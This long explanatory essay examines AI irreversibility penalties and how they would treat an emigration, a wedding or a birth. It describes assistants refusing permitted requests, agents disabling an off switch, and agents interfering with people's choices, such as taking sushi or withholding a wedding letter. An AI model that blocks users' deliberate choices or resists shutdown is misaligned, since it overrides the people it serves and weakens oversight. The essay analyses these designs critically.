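# Irreversible life choices and AI systems that penalize irreversible change

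## Why a cautious AI avoids irreversible change, and why people sometimes choose it

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence discourage an AI system from making changes that nobody can later undo. They usually do this with an irreversibility penalty. The designer gives the system a score to raise and subtracts points whenever its actions put earlier or alternative situations out of reach. Researchers developed the idea on simulated robots that break things on the way to a goal, where it makes good sense. The penalty is harder to justify when the AI works for a person, because people marry, have children and emigrate knowing that they cannot fully undo these choices, and some value the choice partly for that reason.

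In a hypothetical case, a woman who has lived in a country for ten years on a residence permit decides to leave for good. She asks an AI assistant with access to her email and accounts to give notice on her flat, send her resignation and file the form that surrenders the permit. The assistant's developer has built it to avoid actions it cannot undo, which include all three of the steps she requested.

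Developers already build safeguards like this. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database) into five classes according to what someone could restore afterwards. By default, their software asks for approval before any action in the upper three classes. They say the earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, it can be written back without another person's help, and no outsider has already seen the change or acted on it. A resignation letter doesn't meet these conditions once the employer has opened it, and the permit doesn't because only the immigration authority can grant it again. *POLAR* (2026), a similar safeguard for service agents, looks for steps that would reverse or compensate for a proposed action, and gives the lowest possible score to a step that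 permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system.

An approval gate leaves the decision with the user, while a penalty acts earlier by shaping what the system learns to do. The reasoning behind the penalty goes back to an example of a robot that knocks over a vase because its goal covers only the task it was given.

### The vase and the omelette

Most of this research assumes a training method called reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a world and receives a numerical reward after each action. The world's state is a complete description of it at a given moment. Training shifts the program's behaviour towards whatever collects the most reward over time. A penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward.

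*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary robot that earns its reward by moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, but the robot could go around it. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that saves any time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything that a robot might damage. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change that an AI causes but its task does not require. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, defined side effects in much the same way on the podcast AXRP.

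Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare breaking the vase with making an omelette. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking the vase. They chose a penalty over a ban because they wanted a rule that deters the agent from breaking the vase but lets it break the eggs. A flat ban on putting the starting state out of reach would stop the agent from ever making the omelette. Under a penalty, the agent spares the vase because the penalty for breaking it outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through it, but it still breaks the eggs because the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them.

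This depends on setting the penalty at the right size. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn that if a designer starts with a heavy penalty and reduces it step by step, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

The emigrant cannot leave for good without giving up her flat, job and permit, just as a cook cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so strictly speaking none of these losses is a side effect. A penalty that measures only irreversibility still counts them, and the assistant will go ahead only if the reward for the task outweighs the penalty. In a simulated kitchen, the designer specifies the reward for making the omelette, but nobody has specified what emigrating is worth to her.

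### Why designers turned to reversibility

Designers want an AI to avoid harm, but harm is hard to specify. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a very powerful AI could filter the spam from an account by shutting down the internet, or cure a patient's cancer by killing every cell in her body. The designer can forbid the AI to kill anyone, then forbid it to imprison anyone, then add a rule about liberty, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. They propose asking for low impact instead, so that even a badly chosen goal leads to a few more filtered messages and little else. Krakovna called this "minimalistic value alignment" on AXRP. A designer who cannot specify everything people want may still be able to rule out the catastrophes.

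The proposal assumes that people have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so, as Amodei and colleagues argue, a random disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better. This is hard to dispute for vases and furniture, but much less obvious for a person's life. Someone who has decided to emigrate, for example, has concluded that a different life would suit her better than her current one.

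Designers still need a way to measure low impact, since every action changes the future in countless small ways, and reversibility offers one. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent on a board earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, and a box is in the way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent could still push it back. A second score, which the agent never sees, subtracts ten points for a box in a corner and five for a box against a wall. They suggested that designers could build a penalty on irreversible actions into the reward itself.

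The agent in this test does not need to know what the box is for or whether anyone cares about it, which is the main appeal of penalizing irreversible change. If a designer guesses wrong about what people value, people can notice the mistake, but they can correct it only if the resulting change is reversible.

The cautious agent preserves what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open, usually because one may learn something before making it. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that people would do a great deal to keep the possibility of another child, even if they are not at all sure that they want one. He also retells a case from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who asked whether to log a virgin redwood forest or keep it for recreation. As long as the authorities cannot yet judge the costs and benefits,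 it is worth paying something to wait, because the forest can still be logged later but cannot be restored once it is cut down.

Fisher later stated the conditions in general terms. Costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect that time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. An AI designer who does not know what people value seems to meet all three. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the resulting policy as paying a premium "to freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. The emigrant may not meet the conditions, because she may have already done her learning. The job abroad may also be gone if she waits. Sunstein warns that every option in a decision can involve irreversible losses.

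Any penalty on change also needs a baseline, the situation with which the designer compares the result of the AI's action. It could be the starting state or what would have happened had the AI done nothing. Amodei and colleagues noticed that a robot penalized for departures from the starting state will resist changes from any source, including other people. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing is not a safe baseline either when the AI is driving a car down a highway. In the emigrant's case, the penalty for her departure is large if the baseline is her life last month, but small if it is what would have happened had the assistant done nothing, because she would have posted the letters herself.

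Reversibility is therefore a measurable proxy for what designers care about. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harm to others, and say there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The reversibility proxy can flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but calls for no special precautions. Waghmare and Sufi note that an action someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. Undoing an action can also do damage. In their database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created could make everything look as it had before, while erasing a row that somebody else had since added.

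Krakovna told AXRP that a measure of impact probably cannot be useful without some information about what people value. That is a large concession, since much of the appeal of low impact was that designers might not need that information. She still sees a possible advantage in keeping a separate low-impact term, because it might make the system's goals easier for people to inspect.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

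A choice is irreversible if the chooser cannot return to their earlier situation without unacceptable sacrifice. A workable definition has to be this narrow, because time runs one way and so every act is in one sense irreversible. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit remarks in *Opting*, a mid-1980s essay on life's big decisions, that one can lower a raised arm but not unraise it.

Much there depends on what "acceptable" means, and writers seldom spell out such things. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the terms and found that about three quarters never defined them. The problem also arises in software. *Can You Undo It?* compared the project's own draft labels for 148 tools with ratings by one of its two authors, and they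 matched in only 75 cases. The reviewer mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the figure doesn't show who was right, but some of the differences were about who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider has seen the change.

In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. A different division is more useful for life choices.

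**Physically impossible to undo.** Nobody can unbreak an egg or bring back the dead. Buhr and colleagues distinguish categorical irreversibility, where no reversal is possible at all, from relative irreversibility, where a change is irreversible only on the timescales people care about.

Sunstein says that people can restore even a lost forest, so the question is often how much it would cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can take back steps in the middle of a task, classifies an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the compensation costs too much. A cost that stops one person may only inconvenience another, so a designer cannot identify this kind of irreversibility from physical facts alone.

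Some choices can be reversed legally, but their effects on a person's life remain. A court can end a marriage, but the couple will still have been married for those years. An emigrant can move back and regain every formal right, yet find that they can't resume their old life. Waniek's *Obcy we własnym domu* (roughly, "strangers in their own home"), which draws on interviews with young Poles living in Germany, describes them becoming more critical of Poland and feeling increasingly estranged on visits home.

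**Impossible to undo because the chooser has changed.** Ullmann-Margalit argues that after some decisions, the idea of going back may be meaningless, because the decision has altered the beliefs and desires of the person who would go back. One can wish for it only as one might wish to be a Rothschild. The philosopher L. A. Paul later called such changes transformative experiences, which teach people what they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. *Revisable by Design* separates what a software agent has taken in from what it has done to the world. It treats the agent's own beliefs as always recoverable, because an operator can cut the later part of the text the agent works from, which nobody can do for a person who has emigrated.

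Marriage, parenthood and emigration combine these meanings to different degrees. Marriage is irreversible mainly in the sense that people can end it legally but can't return to the lives they had before. Where law or custom makes divorce hard, the difficulty of reversing it also matters. Marriage may also change the spouses, though slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love can transform people through a series of steps, none of them transformative on its own, and how ending a long relationship can transform them again.

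Having a child is the strictest case of an irreversible choice. Paul writes in *Choosing the self we want to be* that parents cannot undo a child's existence, and that they remain biological parents even if they give the child up for adoption. Having a child also abruptly changes many of the people who choose it.

Emigration is formally the easiest of the three choices to reverse, but it perhaps also has the greatest mix of reversible and irreversible parts. The woman with the permit can fly back and, with some difficulty, find another flat and job. But she can regain her right of residence only if an authority agrees, and by then she may no longer want her old life. A designer who gives "irreversible" a single meaning will probably misjudge at least one of these choices.

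### Choosing the point of no return

People still make irreversible choices, often knowingly. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and the Zionist pioneers who left everything behind in the 1920s to settle in Palestine and become a new kind of person. Changing themselves was much of the pioneers' purpose, so an adviser who offered them a fully reversible version would have misunderstood the plan. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025) lists more ordinary choices whose effects are often irreversible, including emigrating, quitting a job and ending a long relationship.

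Ullmann-Margalit calls such a decision "opting". A person who opts, by her definition, knows that they have a real choice and that they cannot go back, unlike someone who drifts into a new life. The life they didn't choose stays with them as a kind of shadow, and they may judge the chosen one against it. An assistant that sees only a resignation letter and a form cannot tell whether its user is opting or drifting.

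Whoever writes the rule for that assistant first needs a way to measure irreversibility, and should check what it implies about a wedding or a birth before relying on it. They also need to decide whether the emigrant's acts count or only the assistant's. To judge whether losing her options harms the emigrant, they need some account of what binding commitments, and the changes they bring, do for people. Once they have settled these questions, they can decide what the rule should protect, which may or may not be reversibility, and what the assistant should do when she asks it to send the letter.

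## Measuring irreversibility, and what the measure says about a wedding or a birth

An irreversibility penalty needs a number for how much an action has put out of reach. The best-known formulas date from 2018 to 2020, when researchers tested them on small simulated worlds, and they are simple enough to work through by hand for a marriage. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues set out, the AI receives the following after every action:

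reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the new situation is from the baseline, which in the examples below is the person's situation before the AI acts. The designer picks β (beta), a positive number that sets how many points the AI loses for each unit of deviation.

The deviation is the hard part to compute. A designer lists the possible states and the moves between them, then works out how easily the AI could get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. If the AI needs at least n steps to get from x to y, the reachability is γⁿ, where γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81. The state the AI is already in has a reachability of 1, and a state it can never get to has a reachability of 0. If chance affects where a move leads, R is the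 highest average of γⁿ that any plan achieves.

A designer can also set γ to exactly 1, so that distance stops mattering. This undiscounted reachability is 1 if the AI can eventually reach the state and 0 if it can't. When chance is involved, it is the highest probability the AI can achieve of ever reaching the state.

### Why "can it go back?" is too crude

The obvious way to measure deviation is to ask whether the AI can return to the baseline:

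unreachability = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

Without discounting, unreachability is 0 if the agent can return to the starting state and 1 if it can't. This measure fails on the box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the short route leaves a box stuck in a corner. On the careful route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back, but doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box. It can't restore the exact starting arrangement on either route, so unreachability is 1 both times and the agent gains nothing by taking the careful route.

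Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent in this world with each candidate penalty. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best one. They scaled the results so that 1 meant the agent took the careful route and 0 meant it left the box in the corner. The agent with the unreachability penalty scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty. Since none of these values of β helped, the fault was in the measure.

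The same fault occurs whenever a task requires an irreversible step. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that collected coins in a puzzle where boxes stood in the way. The coins vanished when collected, so collecting the first one made it impossible to return to the starting state. After that, an agent rewarded only for being able to return lost no further reward by making other irreversible changes, and it pushed the boxes against the walls to save time.

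An assistant with this penalty would treat the emigrant's affairs the same way. It would incur the full penalty once it surrendered her residence permit. If it could then finish sooner by wiping a laptop that holds the only copy of her photographs, the penalty would not deter it.

### Counting what is lost

Relative reachability looks at every state the AI might have wanted to reach, and averages the losses:

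relative reachability = (1/n) × Σ max(R(baseline; x) − R(current; x), 0)

Here n is the number of states, and the sum (Σ) runs over every state x. The term inside the brackets is how much harder x is to reach now than from the baseline. In this version, called truncated, the "max" replaces negative results with 0, so states that have become easier to reach don't count. An absolute version drops the "max" and counts the size of every difference, so gains add to the total just as losses do. Both versions solved the box world, because a box in the corner rules out many more arrangements than a box on the right.

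The measure also protects the emigrant's photographs. Suppose a designer describes her situation by four yes-or-no facts: whether she has the permit, a flat, a job and the photographs. There are then sixteen possible states. If she can lose and regain flats and jobs in any combination, but can never regain the permit or the photographs, then surrendering the permit makes eight states unreachable, and the penalty is 1/2. Wiping the laptop as well raises the penalty to 3/4, so the assistant now has a reason not to wipe it.

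The second loss adds only half as much to the penalty as the first, though, and each further loss adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one rules out half of all possible arrangements, so breaking the other ninety-nine can at most double the penalty. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, proposed a measure that grows roughly in proportion to the number of vases broken. They trained a function to give each state a number that tends to rise as time passes, and penalized the AI for any rise it caused.

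Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the AI some auxiliary goals besides its task and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the AI could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing on this step, and the vertical bars mean that a change in either direction counts. The designer divides the penalty by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the sum of these values over all the goals when the AI does nothing for a step, so that the units of the goals don't matter. The designer then multiplies the quotient by λ (lambda), which plays the same role as β, and subtracts the result from the reward.

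The goals can be chosen at random. Turner and colleagues used thirty random goals by default and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that most goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of every plan that needs a clean floor, including plans the designer never thought of. Relative reachability is a special case in which each goal is to reach one particular state.

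Turner and colleagues penalize an AI for gains in ability as well as losses because they had shutdown in mind. An AI that avoids being turned off can pursue every goal better than one that has been turned off, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, with one choice of baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. This is a good reason to penalize increases in an AI's own power, but it doesn't carry over to a wedding.

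### The wedding

A small model of marriage needs three states: never married (N), married (M) and divorced (D). A person can move from N to M, from M to D, and from D back to M by remarrying. Nobody can move back to N. The table shows how reachable each state is before and after the wedding.

| State to reach | From N, undiscounted | From M, undiscounted | From N, discount 0.9 | From M, discount 0.9 |
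|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Without discounting, the wedding makes one of the three states unreachable and leaves the others as they were. Relative reachability is therefore (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 1/3. If the AI earns 1 point for helping with the wedding, its total is 1 − β/3. Once β exceeds 3, that total is negative and the AI does better by declining. Under plain unreachability, it would decline once β exceeds 1.

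This assumes that the AI is penalized only once. If it remains the couple's assistant and the designer still compares their situation with the day before the wedding, it loses the same β/3 points at every step. After ten steps, a β of just over 0.3 is enough to make helping a mistake. Penalties that compare each action with doing nothing at that moment avoid this, because they count each change only once.

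The same measure assigns no penalty to divorce. Married and divorced people can both reach M and D, so the deviation is 0 if the baseline is the marriage. An assistant with β set to 4 would file the divorce papers without penalty, even though it would refuse to book the registry office for the wedding.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the truncated penalty for the wedding is still 1/3. The absolute penalty is (1 + 0.1 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.397, which lowers the threshold for β to about 2.5. The extra 0.1 comes from the couple being married rather than one step away from it, and the extra 0.09 from divorce, the legal remedy, being one step closer. Attainable utility gives the same average if its three goals are to reach N, M and D once each. About a sixth of the penalty therefore comes from the AI doing what the couple asked and bringing divorce closer.

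A designer might object that nobody needs to return to never having been married. Many forms list only "single" and "married". If the designer merges N and D into one state called "single", people can move freely between the two remaining states, and the undiscounted penalty for a wedding falls to 0, even though nothing about the law or the couple has changed. With a discount of 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 in the truncated version and 0.1 in the absolute one.

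### The birth

Parenthood can be modeled with only two states, childless and parent, and one possible move, from childless to parent. Someone who has a child can no longer reach one of the two states, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/2. An AI that earns 1 point for helping will therefore decline to help once the penalty weight β exceeds 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the truncated penalty stays at 1/2 and the absolute penalty rises to 0.55.

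The birth therefore gets a larger penalty than the wedding only because its list of states is shorter, though many people would agree with the ranking. If the designer adds a state for parents of two, the penalty for a first child falls to 1/3, the same as for a wedding. If the designer instead splits "childless" into three states, such as student, employee and traveller, between which people can move freely, the penalty rises to 3/4. The penalty depends on how finely the designer divides the states before and after the change.

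Defenders of these penalties can fairly reply that, as with the omelette, the penalty is only meant to steer the AI towards a less destructive way of doing its task. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest β that still let the agent complete the task. A designer who did this for weddings would set β just under 3, and the assistant would book the registry office while trying to avoid other irreversible changes.

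That works for a robot with one task and a designer who can adjust it. A personal assistant gets many kinds of request and probably has one β for all of them. If it earns 1 point for each request, a β of 2.5 lets it help with weddings but makes it decline to help anyone become a parent. Setting a different reward for each kind of request would fix this, but the designer would have to know how much having a child matters to the person asking.

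### Why a step that cannot be undone always costs something

The results for marriage and parenthood follow from a general fact about undiscounted reachability. Suppose a step leads from state s to state t in a deterministic world, where each action has a single certain result.

The AI could already reach from s anything it can reach from t, by first taking the step to t, so the step adds no states to those it can reach. If the step can't be undone, the AI loses access to at least one state, s itself, which was reachable before because the AI was already there. With n states in the list, the penalty is therefore at least 1/n.

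If the step can be undone, the AI can go from t back to s and from there to anything it could reach before. The same states are then reachable from s and t, so the penalty is 0. Undiscounted relative reachability, measured against the state just before a step, is therefore the share of all states that the step makes permanently unreachable. The truncated and absolute versions give the same penalty because no states become newly reachable.

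The measure gives the couple no credit for being married, because M has a reachability of 1 both for someone who could marry and for someone who has married. The formula counts the option that the couple used up but has no term for the good of having used it. Any credit for that good has to come from the task reward, a separate number that the designer must supply.

The conclusion applies to change in general, so it doesn't depend on marriage being risky or unwise. For example, someone who learns to read can't go back to being illiterate, so an AI tutor receives a penalty for teaching them if the designer lists illiteracy as a state.

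### What discounting, chance and weights change

Discounting makes gains possible, because a step that brings some states closer raises their reachability. These gains don't offset the losses in either version of the measure, since the truncated version ignores them and the absolute version adds them to the penalty. A designer could write a third version that subtracts gains from losses. In the marriage model with a discount of 0.9, the penalty for the wedding would then be (1 − 0.1 − 0.09)/3, or 0.27, so the gains would not offset the loss of N even when counted in full.

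The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows how lopsided this can be. They replaced the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some particular state. One of their worked examples has two states and a one-way move between them, which is the same shape as childless and parent. Let F(0) be the probability that the future task concerns the first state and F(1) the probability that it concerns the second. If the AI has no other reward, it does better by staying in the first state whenever

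F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

With γ at 0.9, the AI favours staying in the first state unless the second is at least ten times as likely to be wanted. With γ at 0.99, the ratio is a hundred. If the second state is parenthood, the AI favours childlessness even for someone who is nine times as likely to want things that only a parent can have, because it can keep the first state now, move to the second later, and lose very little by waiting. Krakovna and colleagues then added a baseline policy, a default course of action that the AI compares with its own, so that the AI would not resist changes that were going to happen anyway.

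The proof holds in a slightly weaker form when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a couple have one round of fertility treatment left, with a 60 per cent chance of success, and will stay childless if it fails. Before the treatment, the undiscounted reachability of parenthood is 0.6. If the treatment succeeds, reachability rises to 1, which could not happen in a deterministic world. But no action can raise the reachability of any state when averaged over the action's possible outcomes, because the earlier figure already assumed the best available plan.

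The model has three states: still able to try, parent, and childless for good. After a success, the couple can no longer reach the first, which adds 1 to the sum. They have also lost a 0.4 chance of reaching the third, which adds 0.4. The truncated penalty is therefore 1.4/3, or about 0.47. Oddly, more than a quarter of that is for no longer being able to fail. The absolute version also counts the rise in their chance of parenthood, which brings the penalty to 0.6.

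**Weights** help more. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value being able to reach some states much more than others, and suggest giving each state a weight in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. If the weights add up to 1, the undiscounted penalty for the wedding is the weight on N. A couple who don't value being able to return to never having married would give N a weight of 0, and the penalty would disappear.

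That is an improvement, but weights can at best reduce a penalty to zero, not turn it into a credit. However much the couple value being married, a large weight on M has no direct effect on the undiscounted sum, because M is reachable both before and after the wedding.

### A bucket of water

Merging "never married" with "divorced" removed the penalty for a wedding, so the penalty depends heavily on which differences the designer records. *Reversible changes* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and the robot will cross fastest if it kicks the bucket in as it runs. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

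Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people care about, even though its physical action is the same in every case. If they want roughly a bucketful of water, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring them will take a lot of work. If a widow has kept the water from her husband's last bath, nothing can restore it.

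Stuart_Armstrong adds that nearly all actions are irreversible, strictly speaking, and that people call a change reversible when they can get back to something close enough that the difference doesn't matter to them. Plain unreachability fails under the strict sense. If the designer describes the world molecule by molecule, the AI can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and gives the AI no reason to prefer one action to another. The robot also can't play safe by always sparing the bucket, because every action conflicts with some possible goal, and a robot that respected all possible goals would never move.

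Turner replied in the comments that attainable utility preservation "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". In his view, differences between world states count as impact only insofar as they change what agents can achieve. The designer can define the auxiliary goals over what the AI observes, without deciding whether molecules count. He wants to rule out an AI that takes over people's power to get what they want, and the salts in a bucket are a distraction from that.

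Another commenter argued that this might also work for the bucket, because a fresh bucket with the same salts would do just as well for most goals that need the water. The penalty should then be large when the mixture is hard to recreate and small when it is easy, even if the method has no information about human preferences. He was unsure whether the method would behave that way in practice.

The argument is plausible for industrial water but gives the wrong answer for the bathwater, which is easy to replace for every goal except the widow's. For most goals that involve money, housing or health, a divorced person may be about as well placed as someone who never married, so a measure based on ordinary goals would rate a wedding as nearly reversible. For a goal that depends on never having married, as some religious vocations might, the wedding would count as a total loss. Under Turner's shift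 from states to goals, the designer still has to choose a list, but of goals instead of states. The shift may be enough to prevent catastrophes, which would set back the goals on almost any list, but it doesn't determine how heavily to penalize a wedding.

In the same discussion, Krakovna said the core of the objection is that a measure with no information about human values can't distinguish a treasured bucket from an ordinary one. She was content to let designers supply some of that information, through weights on states or goals, as long as they needed less than a full account of what people want.

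Software developers already make such choices. When Waghmare and Sufi tested whether actions on a database could be undone, they had to declare what counted as the same state. They chose the logical structure and the rows, but not the file's layout on disk. Even so, after the agent created and then deleted a table in one test, the database held a new, empty internal table. They put such cases in a separate class, for changes that someone can reverse except for a limited difference that the user accepts. Divorce fits that description quite well, and the person who was married has to accept the difference.

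### Whose abilities the formulas count

In all these formulas, reachability and attainable utility describe what the AI can do. R(x; y) depends on the best plan the AI could follow, and Qᵢ on the reward the AI could collect. The marriage calculation ignored this by treating the couple's moves as moves the AI could make.

In the model with only two states, single and married, the undiscounted penalty for a wedding was 0. The penalty rises to 1/2 if the AI can book a wedding but can't bring about a divorce. The couple can still divorce, but the measure counts only what the AI can reverse. An AI with enough influence to break up the marriage would still have a penalty of 0. The more power the AI has over people's lives, the more reversible their choices look by this measure, which is the opposite of what a cautious designer would want.

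Turner and colleagues had a good reason to focus on the AI's abilities. They assume that the designer will probably specify the task wrongly at first and correct it later. The correction is useless if the AI has already smashed the equipment needed for the corrected task, so the AI should stay able to do whatever the designer eventually asks. This reason doesn't apply to a couple's future choices, because the couple will make those themselves and may not want the AI involved.

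*From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the future options of a single agent. The paper focuses instead on a supervisor's options, in particular whether someone in charge of a group of AI agents can still stop a specified effect after the agents have learned new ways to produce it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) trains a network to score each action by the harm it may cause the person affected, including harm that follows because the action leaves too little time to help. The simulated people ask only for water, so the score doesn't need to represent anyone's plans. A designer could also try to measure the person's own abilities directly, but that raises other problems.

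### What became of the methods

Exact relative reachability did not scale far beyond small grids, because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states. The exact version of the future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 also scaled poorly, running out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network approximation avoided the memory problem, but in the box world an agent using it still caused about 0.22 side effects per round, while one using the exact version caused none. In 2026, Waghmare and Sufi cited relative reachability as a precedent but used fixed classes of action instead.

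Attainable utility preservation has lasted better, mostly as part of larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses it in a system meant to accept correction and shutdown. The system has five separate scores, ranked so that a gain on a lower one can't make up for a loss on a higher one. Waiting for a human's approval comes first, low impact comes fourth, and usefulness at the task comes last. In the wedding example, this is equivalent to β always being above the threshold. If two options are equal on the first three scores, the assistant takes the one with less impact, however much the couple would gain from the other.

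In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty for agents built on language models. They point out that the original requires the designer to work out the best possible performance on every auxiliary goal, and offers no principled way to choose λ. In their version, a group of weaker overseers, which can be smaller AI models, scores each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the ones for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The system raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after safe ones, so nobody has to guess the right value in advance.

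This removes the list of states, so there is no longer a question of whether "divorced" is the same as "single". But Overman and Bayati kept the absolute value from the original formula, so an overseer adds the same amount to the penalty whether it rates booking the registry office as much better than doing nothing or worse by the same margin.

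## Telling the person's own act from the AI's

A penalty on irreversible change has to separate what the AI does from what people do for themselves. Otherwise the AI loses points whenever somebody marries, has a child or moves abroad, which gives it a reason to stop them. When an AI prevents changes that people or nature would make because its penalty counts them, researchers call this interference. Whether it happens depends mostly on the designer's choice of baseline, the state against which the penalty measures change.

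### The sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt moves a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and on the way it can push the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square. Routes that do this take the same number of steps as routes that don't, so the task gives the agent no reason to touch the food or avoid it.

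They tried three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the situation in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the situation that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the situation that would exist if the agent had acted as it did until its latest step, and then done nothing for that step.

Each agent trained for 10,000 rounds, and the scores are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the agent left the food alone, and 0 meant it took the food. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the inaction and stepwise baselines, every kind of penalty brought the score close to 1. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties lowered it to 0, making the agent take food it would usually have left alone without a penalty.

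Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any of the many states with sushi that it could reach at the start. A comparison with the starting state doesn't distinguish the person's act from the agent's, so the agent loses as many points as if it had destroyed the food itself. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt, the sushi survives and the agent keeps its points.

Plain unreachability, which measures only whether the agent can return to the exact starting state, didn't cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. The belt moves the dish along and the agent can't restore the original arrangement, so the penalty was 1 on every route, as in the box world. If the agent could have returned an uneaten dish to the start of the belt, it probably would have. Krakovna told AXRP that the lack of interference was an artifact of the gridworld, and that she would otherwise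 expect this measure to make the agent take the sushi.

In a 2020 version of the test, Krakovna and colleagues made the agent take a longer route to interfere with the dish. An agent rewarded for keeping possible future tasks achievable still removed the dish in every round. When they added a baseline policy of doing nothing, the agent stopped interfering entirely. When a neural network estimated the reward, the baseline policy cut the average from 0.64 interferences per round to 0.05.

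A wedding makes an earlier state unreachable, much as eating a meal does. With a starting-state baseline, the AI in the three-state marriage model loses β/3 points at every step after the wedding, even if the couple arrange everything themselves. If it handles their post, it can avoid the loss by withholding the letter from the registry office to prevent the wedding. Krakovna added in a note to the AXRP episode that an agent with this incentive may try to gain control of its surroundings, to keep them stable and prevent people from eliminating options.

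### What would have happened anyway

Both inaction baselines remove this incentive when the couple act independently. If they marry without the AI's help, they are married both in the real world and in the imagined world where the AI did nothing, so the penalty is 0. The same goes for an emigrant who posts her own letters. An AI with an inaction baseline can let people make irreversible choices on their own, however large the weight on its penalty.

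The 2020 paper turns this into a definition. Suppose the designer removes the task reward, so that the agent collects only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. Let W(π) be the total the agent can then expect, with later amounts discounted, if it follows a course of action π from the start. Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if, for some π,

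W(π) > W(π′)

An AI without a task should gain nothing by intervening. Krakovna and colleagues met this condition by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that had followed the baseline policy. If the real agent needs n steps to complete a possible future task and the imaginary one needs n′, the credit for that task is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The imaginary agent has let the person eat the sushi, so it can never complete a task that needs the sushi. The credit for that task is therefore 0 whether or not the real agent saves the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

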